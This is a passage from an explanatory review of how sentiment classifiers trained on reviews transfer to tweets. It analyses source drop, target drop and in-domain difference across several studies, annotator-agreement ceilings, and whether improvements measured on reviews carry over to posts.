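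Training had three stages. The network started with word vectors, usually learned from a large unlabelled collection of text. It then learned from millions of automatically labelled texts, using star ratings as labels for reviews and smileys for tweets. Only the last stage used one of the eight hand-labelled corpora. The score is the average F1 of the positive and negative classes, as in the earlier SemEval competitions.

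| Hand-labelled training texts | Number | Score on SemEval tweets | Score on the other tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemEval tweets | 8,226 | 0.691 | 0.525 |
| Other tweets (DAI) | 3,274 | 0.554 | 0.734 |
| Reviews (TAC) | 2,152 | 0.480 | 0.395 |
| Reviews (HUL) | 3,156 | 0.392 | 0.404 |
| Reviews (DIL) | 3,420 | 0.365 | 0.381 |
| News (MPQ) | 8,888 | 0.471 | 0.495 |
| Quotations (JCR) | 1,032 | 0.402 | 0.450 |
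| Headlines (SEM) | 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.360 |

On SemEval tweets, the review-trained networks scored 21 to 33 points below the network trained on those tweets. On the other tweets they scored 33 to 35 points below.

But networks trained on one Twitter dataset also lost points when tested on the other, 14 in one direction and 21 in the other direction. Much of the loss therefore comes with any change of dataset, even from one set of tweets to another. Compared with a network trained on different tweets, the review-trained networks were only 7 to 19 points worse on SemEval and 12 to 14 points worse on the other set. This comparison is probably more useful to someone who can't label their own tweets, because their realistic alternative to a review corpus is an existing Twitter corpus.

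Reviews were not the best substitute for tweets as training data. The news-trained network beat all three review-trained ones on the DAI tweets and nearly equalled the best of them on SemEval. Its training set had more than twice as many labelled texts as any of the review corpora, so its performance may have had little to do with the subject matter of news.

The 0.691 and 0.734 are too high, however, because von Grünigen and colleagues used the test set to decide when to stop training. Early stopping normally evaluates the network on separate held-out texts during training and keeps the version that scores best. Here those texts were the test set of the domain the network was trained on. The native score is therefore the best of many on the same test set, while a network from another domain was not selected using that set.

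They also chose the first two training stages by their results, trying twelve combinations for each corpus and using the best in the comparison. For SemEval tweets, the twelve scores ranged from 0.598 to 0.691. Even the lowest is 12 points above the best review-trained network, so picking the best combination can't explain the whole gap. The effect of early stopping is unknown, but it would have to be very large to account for the rest.

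The networks also differed in their second stage of training. The ones trained on labelled reviews had learned from millions of automatically labelled reviews in that stage, whereas the native ones had learned from tweets. This may not matter much. Among networks that received the labelled SemEval tweets and started with the same word representations from news, those with second-stage training on reviews scored 0.685 and those with second-stage training on tweets scored 0.691. The difference could matter more for a network that never gets labelled tweets.

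Unlike Mejova and Srinivasan's reviews, these corpora have a neutral class, which makes up more than half of the training texts in two of them and 18% in the third. The networks still lost more than 20 points on tweets, so adding neutral reviews to the training data doesn't remove the problem.

More varied training data helped considerably. A network trained on all the corpora except SemEval scored 0.658 on SemEval tweets, three points below the network trained on SemEval itself. The mixture included the other Twitter corpus, so this result doesn't show that reviews alone are enough. Labelling some texts from the target domain also helped. Averaged over all eight domains, networks trained on one foreign corpus scored 0.428, and adding half as many target texts as foreign ones raised this to 0.513.

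### From Amazon to other reviews and to tweets

Yuan and colleagues measured a larger drop in accuracy with a stronger model. They thought earlier tests of distribution shift had been too easy, so they set rules for choosing the datasets in BOSS. The training corpus had to be large and varied. The test corpora had to come from different sources, differ in meaning from the training corpus, and cause a large drop in the model's score. For example, in BOSS's toxic-comment section, they rejected one candidate because the model still scored 80% on it.

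For sentiment, they trained on Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. They kept reviews with one, three or five stars and treated these as negative, neutral and positive. They then took 10,000 reviews of each class and fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model from Google. (The paper refers to both the base and the large version of T5 for the same scores, so the size of the model is unclear.)

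| Test texts | Where the labels come from | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb film reviews | Reviewers' ratings | 92.69 |
| Amazon product reviews | Reviewers' ratings | 90.94 |
| Yelp business reviews | Reviewers' ratings | 89.25 |
| SST film-review sentences | Readers | 75.16 |
| SemEval tweets | Readers | 49.90 |
| DynaSent sentences | Readers | 47.38 |

The model lost almost no accuracy when it moved from product reviews to film and restaurant reviews, but it lost 41 points on tweets. This is the clearest evidence that high accuracy on several review sites is a poor predictor of accuracy on Twitter. A developer who had tested the model only on IMDb and Yelp could reasonably have expected it to work on tweets too.

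The table also suggests that Twitter explains only part of the drop. Scores are around 90 on all three test sets labeled from the reviewers' own ratings, and well below that on all three labeled by readers. SST comes from film reviews, like IMDb, but its score is 17 points lower. DynaSent is even harder than the tweets, though it was built from sentences that earlier models tended to get wrong. Shorter texts and a different meaning of "neutral" could therefore account for part of the 41-point drop, even without slang or hashtags.

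Yuan and colleagues probably also made the reviews easier to classify by leaving out those with two or four stars, on which Srirag and colleagues' model did worse. They likewise dropped the SST sentences between neutral and the two extremes. They didn't filter SemEval's tweets this way, so mildly positive and mildly negative ones stayed in. If they had kept all five star ratings, the score on Amazon would probably have been lower and the drop from Amazon to Twitter smaller.

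An accuracy of 49.90% is poor whether or not the test classes were balanced. The paper describes balancing the classes in the SemEval data, which would put random guessing at 33%. If the test tweets kept their original mix, always answering "neutral" would score close to 50%, about the same as the fine-tuned model. A 3-billion-parameter T5 trained on the full Amazon data scored 50.93%, so a bigger model of the same kind barely helped.

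Yuan and colleagues preferred test sets with large drops in accuracy, so the BOSS average reflects difficult shifts and overstates the typical loss when a model moves to a new domain. The model's average accuracy is 57.5 on the three chosen sets (SST, SemEval and DynaSent), but 70.9 when IMDb and Yelp are included. The preference matters less for the tweet figure, because SemEval was the only Twitter dataset among the candidates and so wasn't chosen over an easier set of tweets.

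### Why the sizes differ

The 41-point drop in BOSS and the 21- to 33-point drops in von Grünigen and colleagues' study measure different things. The BOSS figure is a source drop, which is a model's score on reviews minus the same model's score on tweets. The other figures are target drops, which compare two models on tweets by subtracting the review-trained model's score from the tweet-trained model's score. The two measures can differ for a single classifier. The network trained on DIL reviews scored 0.603 on DIL reviews and 0.365 on SemEval tweets, a source drop of 24 points, but its target drop was 33 points.

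Starting scores also affect how far a classifier can fall. The convolutional networks scored only 0.60 to 0.71 on their own reviews, which had hand-made labels and a neutral class, so they couldn't have fallen much further and still been useful. T5 started at 91 on reviews with the middling ratings removed. Accuracy on those reviews and an average of two F1 scores are also different metrics, so a 30-point gap in one isn't necessarily worse than a 25-point gap in the other.

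In these studies, tweet-trained classifiers have higher accuracy or average F1 on their own tweets than review-trained classifiers of the same kind, except in some of Mejova and Srinivasan's smaller comparisons. Matching the topics doesn't remove the loss. The reviews and tweets in that study were about the same products, but the pooled positive classifiers still differed by 24 points. Where the studies show what the errors were, one review-trained classifier labeled far too many tweets "positive" and another labeled far too many "negative". The two would have badly distorted any estimate of the balance of opinion on Twitter, in opposite directions.

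## Is the loss a failure to transfer, or are tweets harder to classify?

The loss usually has both causes, in proportions that vary widely between studies. A classifier that scores 95 on reviews and 70 on tweets may have learned cues that work only in reviews, or the tweets may be so hard that a classifier trained on them would score little more than 70. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for labelled tweets, because training on them can fix failed transfer but not ambiguity in the tweets themselves.

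### Source drop, target drop and in-domain difference

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, imagine a model trained on domain A that scores 90 on A and 75 on domain B, where a model trained on B scores only 80. The A-trained model is just 5 points short of the B-trained one, and the other 10 points of its drop come from B being harder. Most studies would take the 15-point drop as a sign that the model isn't robust.

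The calculation needs three scores on the same measure. SS is the score of the source-trained model on the source domain, ST is the score of that same model on the target domain, and TT is the score of a target-trained model on the target domain. They give three differences:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

in-domain difference = SS − TT

Subtracting TT and adding it back links them:

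SS − ST = (SS − TT) + (TT − ST)

source drop = in-domain difference + target drop

The source drop is the sum of the target drop and the in-domain difference, whatever the three scores are. The target drop measures failed transfer, and the in-domain difference measures how much harder the target is. Most studies report only the source drop, so readers can't tell how large either part is. They often omit TT, the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain, because it requires labelled training texts from that domain.

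Calderon and colleagues sort domain shifts into four scenarios, according to whether each of the two drops is positive or negative. The numbers here come from their thought experiment, in which models trained on domains A, B and C score 90, 80 and 70 when tested on the same domain they were trained on.

| Scenario | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic (A to B) | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
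| Observed (A to C) | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved (C to A) | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | 5 |
| No challenge (C to B) | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −5 |

In the observed scenario, a developer sees the score fall by 15 points, even though the model does better than one trained on the target domain. In the unobserved scenario, the score rises, so the developer sees no problem, but a model trained on the target domain would have scored 5 points higher.

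A negative target drop means that training on a different domain worked better than training on the target domain. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model trained on elementary mathematics problems might solve the warm-up questions in a graduate-level set, while a model trained on the graduate problems might not learn even the basics because the problems are too hard. Too little target data can have the same effect. In the experiments of von Grünigen and colleagues, a network trained on about 1,000 quotations scored 0.457 on other quotations, while one trained on the seven other corpora scored 0.485.

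### Three source drops of about 26 points

In Mansour and colleagues' experiments, the difficulty of classifying tweets accounts for most of the loss. For each of their 27 domains, they trained one classifier on that domain and another on the other 26 combined. Both were maximum-entropy models, a form of logistic regression, and used the 20,000 most predictive words and two-word phrases. The two classes were equally common. The hotel-trained classifier was 95.15% accurate on hotel reviews, while the tweet-trained classifier was 72.82% accurate on tweets. The classifier trained on everything except tweets was 68.50% accurate on tweets.

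The gap between 95.15 and 68.50 is 26.65 points. The in-domain difference accounts for 22.33 of these points and the target drop for only 4.32, so training on labelled tweets would have recovered less than a fifth of the loss.

Strictly, the starting point should be 93.07%, the average in-domain accuracy across the 26 review domains, rather than 95.15%, because the classifier that scored 68.50% was trained on 25 Amazon categories as well as hotels. The source drop is then 24.57 points and the in-domain difference 20.25, which doesn't change the conclusion. The target drop of 4.32 points is less certain. The published accuracies suggest a test set of only 200 tweets (68.5% would be 137 of them), which implies a standard error of about 3.3 points. The target drop could therefore be due to chance, though the in-domain difference is too large for that.

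Von Grünigen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their network trained on HUL reviews scored 0.666 on other HUL reviews and 0.392 on SemEval tweets. Their network trained on tweets scored 0.691 on the SemEval tweets. The source drop is 27.4 points and the target drop is 29.9, so the in-domain difference is −2.5 points. By this measure, the tweets were slightly easier to classify than the reviews, and failed transfer accounts for the entire loss.

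A recent study falls between the two. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, on 10,000 texts from one domain at a time and tested it on four domains. Three contain reviews, and the fourth is Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled by the emoticons people typed in them. All four have two equally common classes. The table shows all the F1 scores, out of 100 and averaged over eight training runs.

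| Study | Review training texts | Score on reviews | Score on tweets | Tweet-trained score | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mansour and colleagues | 26 domains | 95.2 (hotels) | 68.5 | 72.8 | 26.7 | 22.3 | 4.3 |
| von Grünigen and colleagues | HUL | 66.6 | 39.2 | 69.1 | 27.4 | −2.5 | 29.9 |
| Harkare and colleagues | Hotels | 96.7 | 70.9 | 85.6 | 25.8 | 11.1 | 14.7 |
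| Harkare and colleagues | Amazon | 95.4 | 71.0 | 85.6 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| Harkare and colleagues | Films | 93.3 | 62.2 | 85.6 | 31.1 | 7.7 | 23.3 |

The HUL-trained network, the hotel-trained RoBERTa and Mansour and colleagues' pooled classifier have almost the same source drop, but for very different reasons. The 41-point source drop in the BOSS benchmark is therefore not enough to determine how much of the loss came from failed transfer. Measuring that would also require the score of a T5 model trained on the same kind of tweets.

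Harkare and colleagues' results also include a real example of the unobserved scenario. Their tweet-trained RoBERTa scored 85.6 on tweets and 89.0 on Amazon reviews, so moving to reviews seemed to help. But the Amazon-trained model scored 95.4 on those reviews, which gives a target drop of 6.4 points. Transfer from tweets to reviews therefore fails too, although less badly than transfer from reviews to tweets. The two directions differ much more in source drop (−3.4 and 24.4 points) than in target drop (6.4 and 14.5 points).

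### Why the proportions differ

The in-domain difference between reviews and tweets depends as much on the choice of reviews as on the tweets. Mansour and colleagues' starting scores were very high because they used only one-star and five-star reviews. Von Grünigen and colleagues got much lower starting scores with hand-labelled reviews, some of which were neutral. Tweets are harder to classify than clear praise and clear complaint, but they may not be harder than reviews labelled sentence by sentence or with a neutral option.

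The answer also depends on how good the tweet-trained classifier is. Mansour and colleagues had 2,000 labelled tweets, but up to 35,000 labelled reviews for their pooled classifier. If more tweets or a better model had raised the tweet-trained accuracy from 72.82% to 80%, the source drop would still be 26.65 points, but the in-domain difference would shrink to 15.15 and the target drop would grow to 11.50. Some of the apparent difficulty of tweets in that study is therefore probably due to a shortage of training tweets. Von Grünigen and colleagues' tweet-trained network had four times as many hand-labelled tweets, plus millions of automatically labelled ones.

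Varied training data could also help explain Mansour and colleagues' small drop on the target, since they trained on 26 domains rather than one. Pooling also helped von Grünigen and colleagues, but their mixture included other tweets. Harkare and colleagues found little benefit from pooling reviews alone. They trained several RoBERTa-based systems on film, Amazon and hotel reviews together, and these scored between 68.8 and 70.7 on tweets, no better than RoBERTa trained on only Amazon or only hotel reviews. Each of those systems also used a special training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, but it suggests that adding more kinds of review helps much less than adding tweets.

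The neutral class can't explain all of the failed transfer. Harkare and colleagues had no neutral texts and the same balance of classes in both domains, yet their target drops were 15 to 23 points. A neutral class may well make the drop larger, since the label covers different things in reviews and tweets, and the largest target drop in the table comes from the study that had one. But that study also used an older kind of model, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop is due to each.

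The labels affect both parts of the loss. Mansour and colleagues based their labels on moods, which the words of a tweet may barely show. Emoticons are unreliable labels because people also add a smiley to soften a complaint. Such labels lower the score of any classifier, including one trained on tweets. But a tweet-trained classifier can learn the regular part of a labelling rule, for example that being tired counts as negative. A classifier can't learn that rule from reviews, so the resulting errors add to the target drop.

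### From one kind of review to another

Calderon and colleagues measured all three differences on a much larger scale, covering more than 14,000 domain shifts in seven language tasks. The six sentiment domains were airline reviews and five categories of Amazon product reviews (appliances, beauty, books, games and software). Each domain had 10,000 training texts. They fine-tuned models on one domain at a time and tested them on all six.

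| Model | Average in-domain F1 | Average cross-domain F1 | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 | 13.92 | 19.82 |
| DeBERTa-large | 96.21 | 94.10 | 2.11 | 9.60 | 10.25 |

The average source drop equals the average target drop because every domain served as both source and target. The difference in in-domain scores for a shift from books to airlines is the opposite of the difference for a shift from airlines to books, so these differences cancel out in the average. For RoBERTa-large, the average drop is only 3 points, but the worst target drop is nearly 20. A developer who knew only the average would badly underestimate the loss for the worst pair of domains, even though every text in the experiment was a review.

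Across all seven tasks, Calderon and colleagues concluded that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. Their evidence for this is weaker in sentiment analysis than in most of the other tasks. Averaged over models, the in-domain difference could account for 34% of the variation in source drop for fine-tuned sentiment models, compared with 83% for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 95% for summarising. Perhaps the six review domains are too similar in difficulty for the in-domain difference to matter much.

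Differences in wording were a better guide to failed transfer. Calderon and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure, to compare how often the most common words occur in each pair of domains. In sentiment analysis, this divergence had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. If this pattern holds beyond reviews, tweets should have large target drops because their wording is so different. Harkare and colleagues found such drops in their experiments.

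Calderon and colleagues tried to keep everything but the topic constant. Each domain had the same mix of classes and the same amount of training data, and they avoided moving between datasets with different labelling rules. A move from reviews to tweets usually changes all of these, so their average loss of 3 points is weak evidence about tweets. They argue that such a shift would cause larger losses.

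One of their side experiments supports this, though it concerns question answering. They let the share of unanswerable questions vary between domains from 5% to 40%, instead of fixing it at 20%. For RoBERTa-large, the average drop barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.47 points, but the worst target drop rose from 2.53 to 10.55. Changing the share of neutral texts could plausibly affect a sentiment classifier similarly.

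Larger models of the same family generally had smaller drops. Harkare and colleagues seemed to find the opposite when they compared RoBERTa with BERT, an earlier model that scores lower on its source domains. Averaged over the three kinds of review, the source drop on tweets was 27.1 points for RoBERTa and 24.0 for BERT. They suggest that the stronger model relies more on shortcuts that work only in the source domain. RoBERTa's target drop was also larger, at 17.5 points compared with 12.7, so it did transfer worse on average. But most of this difference comes from training on film reviews, after which RoBERTa scored 7 points below BERT on tweets. Trained on hotel reviews, it scored 2 points above BERT, so there is little evidence that stronger models transfer worse in general.

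### Is annotator agreement a ceiling?

Tweets could be hard even for a classifier trained on tweets, because people disagree about their sentiment. If two annotators give a tweet different labels, no classifier can match both. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) proposed in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* that annotator agreement is roughly the highest score a classifier can reach.

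They tested the idea on 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, each labelled negative, neutral or positive, and on several collections about particular subjects. Some of the tweets went to two annotators, and some went to the same annotator twice. The researchers then trained classifiers on the labelled tweets and scored people and classifiers on the same scale, Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

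An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Their version of alpha treats confusing positive with negative as four times as serious as confusing either with neutral. Accuracy between two annotators is the share of tweets that both labeled the same way.

| Tweets | Alpha, two annotators | Alpha, classifier | Accuracy, two annotators | Accuracy, classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
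| English | 0.613 | 0.516 | 0.675 | 0.639 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.528 | 0.614 | 0.626 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.443 | 0.597 | 0.538 |
| Dow Jones shares | 0.438 | 0.475 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| German | 0.344 | 0.425 | 0.497 | 0.610 |

Two people gave the same label to only about two thirds of the English tweets. When one person labelled the same tweet twice, the labels matched only 78% of the time. A three-class accuracy in the 60s is therefore less of a failure than it seems next to the scores on film reviews.

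The English classifier's alpha rose from 0.422 to 0.516 as its training set grew to almost 90,000 tweets. It was still improving at that size but remained below the annotators. The Polish classifier stopped improving at about 150,000 tweets, with an alpha of 0.536, close to the annotators' 0.571. Mozetič and colleagues take this as support for their view that agreement between annotators limits how well a classifier can perform.

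The classifiers for German tweets and tweets about Dow Jones shares scored higher than the agreement between annotators. Mozetič and colleagues discount the German result because two annotators of very different consistency labelled over 90% of those tweets, and they regard an agreement below 0.4 as a sign that the annotation went wrong. Agreement on the tweets about shares was above 0.4, but they point out that few of those tweets had two labels, which makes the estimate of agreement less reliable.

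But a classifier can beat the agreement between annotators even when the estimate is exact. Suppose there are two classes, every text has a right answer, and each annotator independently picks it 80% of the time. Two annotators will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the texts, while a perfect classifier will agree with either of them on 80%. If the benchmark uses the majority label of three such annotators, that label is right 89.6% of the time, so the perfect classifier scores about 90%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use a large set of simulations to argue against the supposed ceiling in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

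The example assumes that disagreement consists of mistakes. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating all such variation as noise, because doing so presupposes a single true label. If 60% of readers would call a tweet neutral and 40% negative, both readings may be legitimate. A classifier then does best by answering "neutral", which matches a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. Averaging the share of readers who choose the most common label over all texts gives a better-founded ceiling on accuracy than the agreement between two people.

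The votes on SemEval's 2016 test tweets allow a rough calculation for its five-point scale. A classifier that always gave the most popular label could match all five annotators on the unanimous tweets, at most four of the five on those with a majority, and at most two of the five on the rest:

(2,760 + 0.8 × 9,944 + 0.4 × 7,928) / 20,632 = 67%

So a classifier would match a randomly chosen annotator at most 67% of the time. Its score against the official labels could be higher, because those labels combine several votes.

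Even 67% probably overstates how often a sixth reader would agree with the majority label, because the calculation uses the same votes to choose that label and to score it. If readers in general are evenly divided between two labels for a tweet, three annotators will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and five annotators one time in sixteen, making the tweet look perfectly clear. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias for emotion labels, where researchers also estimate ceilings from a few annotations per text.

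The choice of agreement measure matters too. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) discusses how uneven classes affect estimates of annotators' reliability, and Mozetič and colleagues' data contain an example. Annotators agreed on 75% of the tweets about shares and 67.5% of the English tweets, but alpha was much lower for the tweets about shares. About 68% of those tweets were neutral, so two people would often agree on them by chance.

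Annotators gave different labels to 32.5% of the English tweets they both read, but only 3.4% got one positive and one negative label. Roughly nine in ten disagreements were therefore about whether a tweet was neutral or expressed an opinion. A two-class benchmark avoids nearly all of these, so ordinary disagreement over polarity is unlikely to explain the low scores on Mansour and colleagues' two-class tweets. Their mood labels and small training set are likelier causes.

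Annotator disagreement can explain why a tweet-trained classifier scores 69 rather than 95, but it doesn't explain the target drop well. Von Grünigen and colleagues scored the HUL-trained and tweet-trained networks on the same 3,813 SemEval tweets with the same labels. Any unclear labels affected both networks, yet the HUL-trained one scored 30 points lower. Labelling may still account for some of that gap, because a network trained on SemEval tweets can learn where SemEval's annotators draw the line between neutral and positive. A review-trained network that draws the line elsewhere loses points even when its answer is a reasonable reading of the tweet.

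## Do improvements measured on reviews carry over to posts?

Large improvements on reviews tend to carry over at least partly to posts, but small ones often don't. Some methods that help on reviews make a classifier worse on tweets.

When a new system beats an old one on reviews, people may assume three things about posts: that the new system is still better, that its lead is just as large, and that several systems would rank in the same order. Suppose systems A, B and C score 90, 91 and 92 on reviews and 60, 60.5 and 60.2 on posts. The first assumption holds when B and C are each compared with A, because both still score higher. The second fails because C's lead over A shrinks from 2 points to 0.2, and the third fails because B now scores higher than C.

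### When scores rise together

The best evidence for carry-over comes from the BOSS benchmark. Yuan and colleagues trained many versions of T5 on Amazon reviews, varying the model size, the number of training texts, the length of training and the number of trainable parameters. When they plotted each version's accuracy on Amazon against its accuracy on tweets, SST and DynaSent, the two rose together in a straight line in all three plots. They describe such lines as having a slope below one, meaning that accuracy rises less on the other dataset than on Amazon.

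Suppose that the score on posts follows a line exactly:

post score = a + b × review score

If one system scores r on reviews and another scores r + g, their difference on posts is

[a + b(r + g)] − [a + br] = bg

If a system's score on posts is a + b × its score on reviews, then a gain of g on reviews becomes a gain of b × g on posts, because the constant a cancels out. With b = 0.5, a two-point gain on reviews becomes a one-point gain on posts. A slope b between zero and one makes gains smaller on posts, but any positive slope keeps the systems in the same order.

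If a system that scores r on reviews scores a + br on posts, its source drop is r − (a + br), or (1 − b)r − a. When b is below one, this drop grows as the review score rises. With a = 5 and b = 0.5, a system that scores 90 on reviews scores 50 on posts, and one that scores 94 on reviews scores 52 on posts. The second system has a larger source drop (42 points instead of 40) but is better on posts.

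Each sentiment plot has two lines. The flatter one mainly fits the small T5 models, and the steeper one, which starts at about 85% on Amazon, fits the base and large models. A small model and a large one could therefore have the same score on Amazon but different scores on tweets. Yuan and colleagues also removed outliers by hand to make the fits clearer, which makes review scores look like better predictors than they are. The paper draws the lines but doesn't report their slopes as numbers, so it doesn't provide a value of b for converting gains.

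Similar linear relationships between test scores are well known in image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 949 models on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but images from another source. A straight line relating the models' CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 scores accounted for 99% of the variation in the CINIC-10 scores. Old and new kinds of model fell on the same line, and changing the settings or the amount of training data only moved a model along it.

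Those lines are straight only after a transformation of both scores. The probit function, written Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point is harder to gain:

Φ⁻¹(post accuracy) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(review accuracy)

In ordinary percentage points, this relation is a curve. Here is an invented example with β = 0.5 and α = −0.64.

| Review accuracy | Post accuracy | Points gained on posts per point gained on reviews, since the row above |
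| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 30.4% | |
| 85% | 45.1% | 0.59 |
| 90% | 50.0% | 0.98 |
| 95% | 57.2% | 1.44 |

When review scores are already high, gains on posts are larger than gains on reviews, because going from 90% to 95% on reviews halves the errors. If sentiment scores behave this way, gains don't always shrink between reviews and posts. The BOSS line is steeper above 85%, which might partly reflect the same effect, though Yuan and colleagues associate it with larger models.

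Some shifts produce no linear relation between source and target accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in tissue images, and models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with higher source accuracy can even have lower target accuracy. Noisy training data and nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer, are enough to cause this. Review corpora plausibly have both, since star ratings are noisy labels for a text and reviews are full of product names and other details irrelevant to sentiment.

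BOSS includes a reversal of this kind, but in detecting toxic comments rather than in sentiment analysis. Models that did better on ordinary comments did worse on comments the researchers altered with typos and distracting sentences. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the better models relied more on superficial cues, which the alterations removed.

Even a reliable line predicts the effect of small gains poorly, because real systems lie slightly above or below it. Suppose b is 0.5 and systems' scores on posts vary around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A 10-point gain on reviews then predicts a 5-point gain on posts. The difference between two systems' deviations has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so the new system has about a 1% chance of being worse on posts. A 0.7-point gain on reviews predicts a 0.35-point gain on posts, and the chance of being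 worse is 43%. Most of the BOSS points come from models trained to very different degrees, with accuracies on Amazon between about 50% and 90%, whereas the differences at issue in research papers are usually much smaller.

### Five training methods

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether five published training methods improve on plain fine-tuning. They trained T5 on Amazon reviews with each method and tested it on the same four test sets. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with plain fine-tuning, which scored 90.94 on Amazon and 49.90 on tweets.

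| Method | How it changes the training | Amazon | SST | DynaSent | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy data augmentation (EDA) | Adds copies of texts with words replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted | +0.72 | +0.66 | −0.99 | −1.88 |
| FreeLB | Shifts the word vectors slightly in directions that cause errors, so the model learns to resist them | +0.45 | +1.50 | +0.56 | −2.02 |
| Focal loss | Gives more weight to texts the model finds hard | +0.08 | +1.60 | −1.18 | +0.21 |
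| Label smoothing | Rewards the model for being slightly less than certain | −0.75 | +1.03 | −0.07 | −3.55 |
| Ensemble | Pairs the model with one that has learned superficial cues, so it has less reason to learn them itself | −40.22 | −11.80 | −5.55 | +5.08 |

EDA and FreeLB would have looked like modest improvements in a paper that tested only on Amazon, but on tweets they lost far more than they had gained. Focal loss improved on both, but by very little. Its gain was slightly larger on tweets, which doesn't fit a slope below one either.

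On film reviews (SST), every method except the ensemble improved the score, including label smoothing, which had lowered it on Amazon. A researcher who tested on product reviews and then on film reviews would have approved both EDA and FreeLB, but neither helps on tweets.

The methods also rank differently on tweets than on Amazon. Excluding the ensemble, the five systems, including plain fine-tuning, form ten pairs. In six of these, the system that scores higher on Amazon also scores higher on tweets, barely more than the five expected by chance. The five systems are within 1.5 points of each other on Amazon but spread over 3.8 points on tweets. If tweet scores followed Amazon scores along a line with a slope below one, the spread would be smaller on tweets, so most of the differences there have some other cause.

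The ensemble ranks last on Amazon and first on tweets. It may have avoided cues that work only in reviews, or it may just answer "neutral" more often. If the test tweets kept their original mix of classes, about half were neutral, so answering "neutral" more often would help on tweets and hurt on Amazon. The ensemble's accuracy on tweets was 54.98%, only about five points above always answering "neutral" on such a mix. It also gets half of its Amazon reviews wrong, so it is no use to anyone who needs to classify both reviews and tweets.

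It is unclear whether the table's plain fine-tuning scores come from the base or the large T5, so the changes may reflect a difference in model size as well as the effect of each method. In the toxic-comment results, EDA's four scores are identical to those of plain fine-tuning, which looks like a copying error. The paper gives a single score for each method, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

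Comparing the methods with each other avoids the doubtful baseline and shows that rankings can reverse between reviews and tweets. EDA scored 0.64 points higher than focal loss on Amazon but 2.09 points lower on tweets. Changing the model size can also reverse the ranking. The 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 0.31 points lower than the plain model in the table on Amazon but 1.03 points higher on tweets.

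### Adaptation from one product to another

None of these five methods uses text from the target domain. Domain adaptation methods usually use unlabelled text from the target domain to help a classifier trained on one domain work on another. Such methods seem well suited to tweets, which are easy to collect but expensive to label.

Structural correspondence learning, or SCL, is one of the best-known examples. Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, based it on "pivots", which are features that are common in both domains and behave the same way in both. In sentiment analysis, "good" and "terrible" are natural pivots. The method has four steps:

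1. Choose m pivots that occur often in the unlabelled texts of both domains.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from the rest of a text whether the pivot occurs in it. This requires no sentiment labels, because the text itself contains the answer.
3. Put the classifiers' weights side by side in a matrix W. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a matrix, to reduce W to a smaller matrix θ with h rows.
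4. Represent each text x by its original features together with the h new features θx, and train the sentiment classifier on the labelled source texts.

Suppose the source is book reviews and the target is electronics reviews. "Well-written" often occurs near "good" in book reviews, as "reliable" does in electronics reviews. Both words therefore help predict the same pivot, so θ gives them similar values. A classifier that has learned from book reviews that "well-written" is positive can then treat "reliable" as positive, even if no labelled review contained that word.

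Blitzer and colleagues first tested SCL on two very different kinds of text, though not for sentiment. They trained a program on *Wall Street Journal* text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then applied it to abstracts of biomedical papers. SCL raised the program's accuracy on the abstracts from 87.9% to 88.9%, and from 68.4% to 72.0% on words missing from the training data.

*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) tested the sentiment version on a much smaller shift, between Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each category had 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, labelled from their star ratings, and no three-star reviews. A classifier could be trained on book reviews and tested on kitchen-appliance reviews, but both sets came from Amazon and had the same labelling rule and class balance. The test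 did not include a neutral class, hashtags or a change from labels given by writers to labels given by readers.

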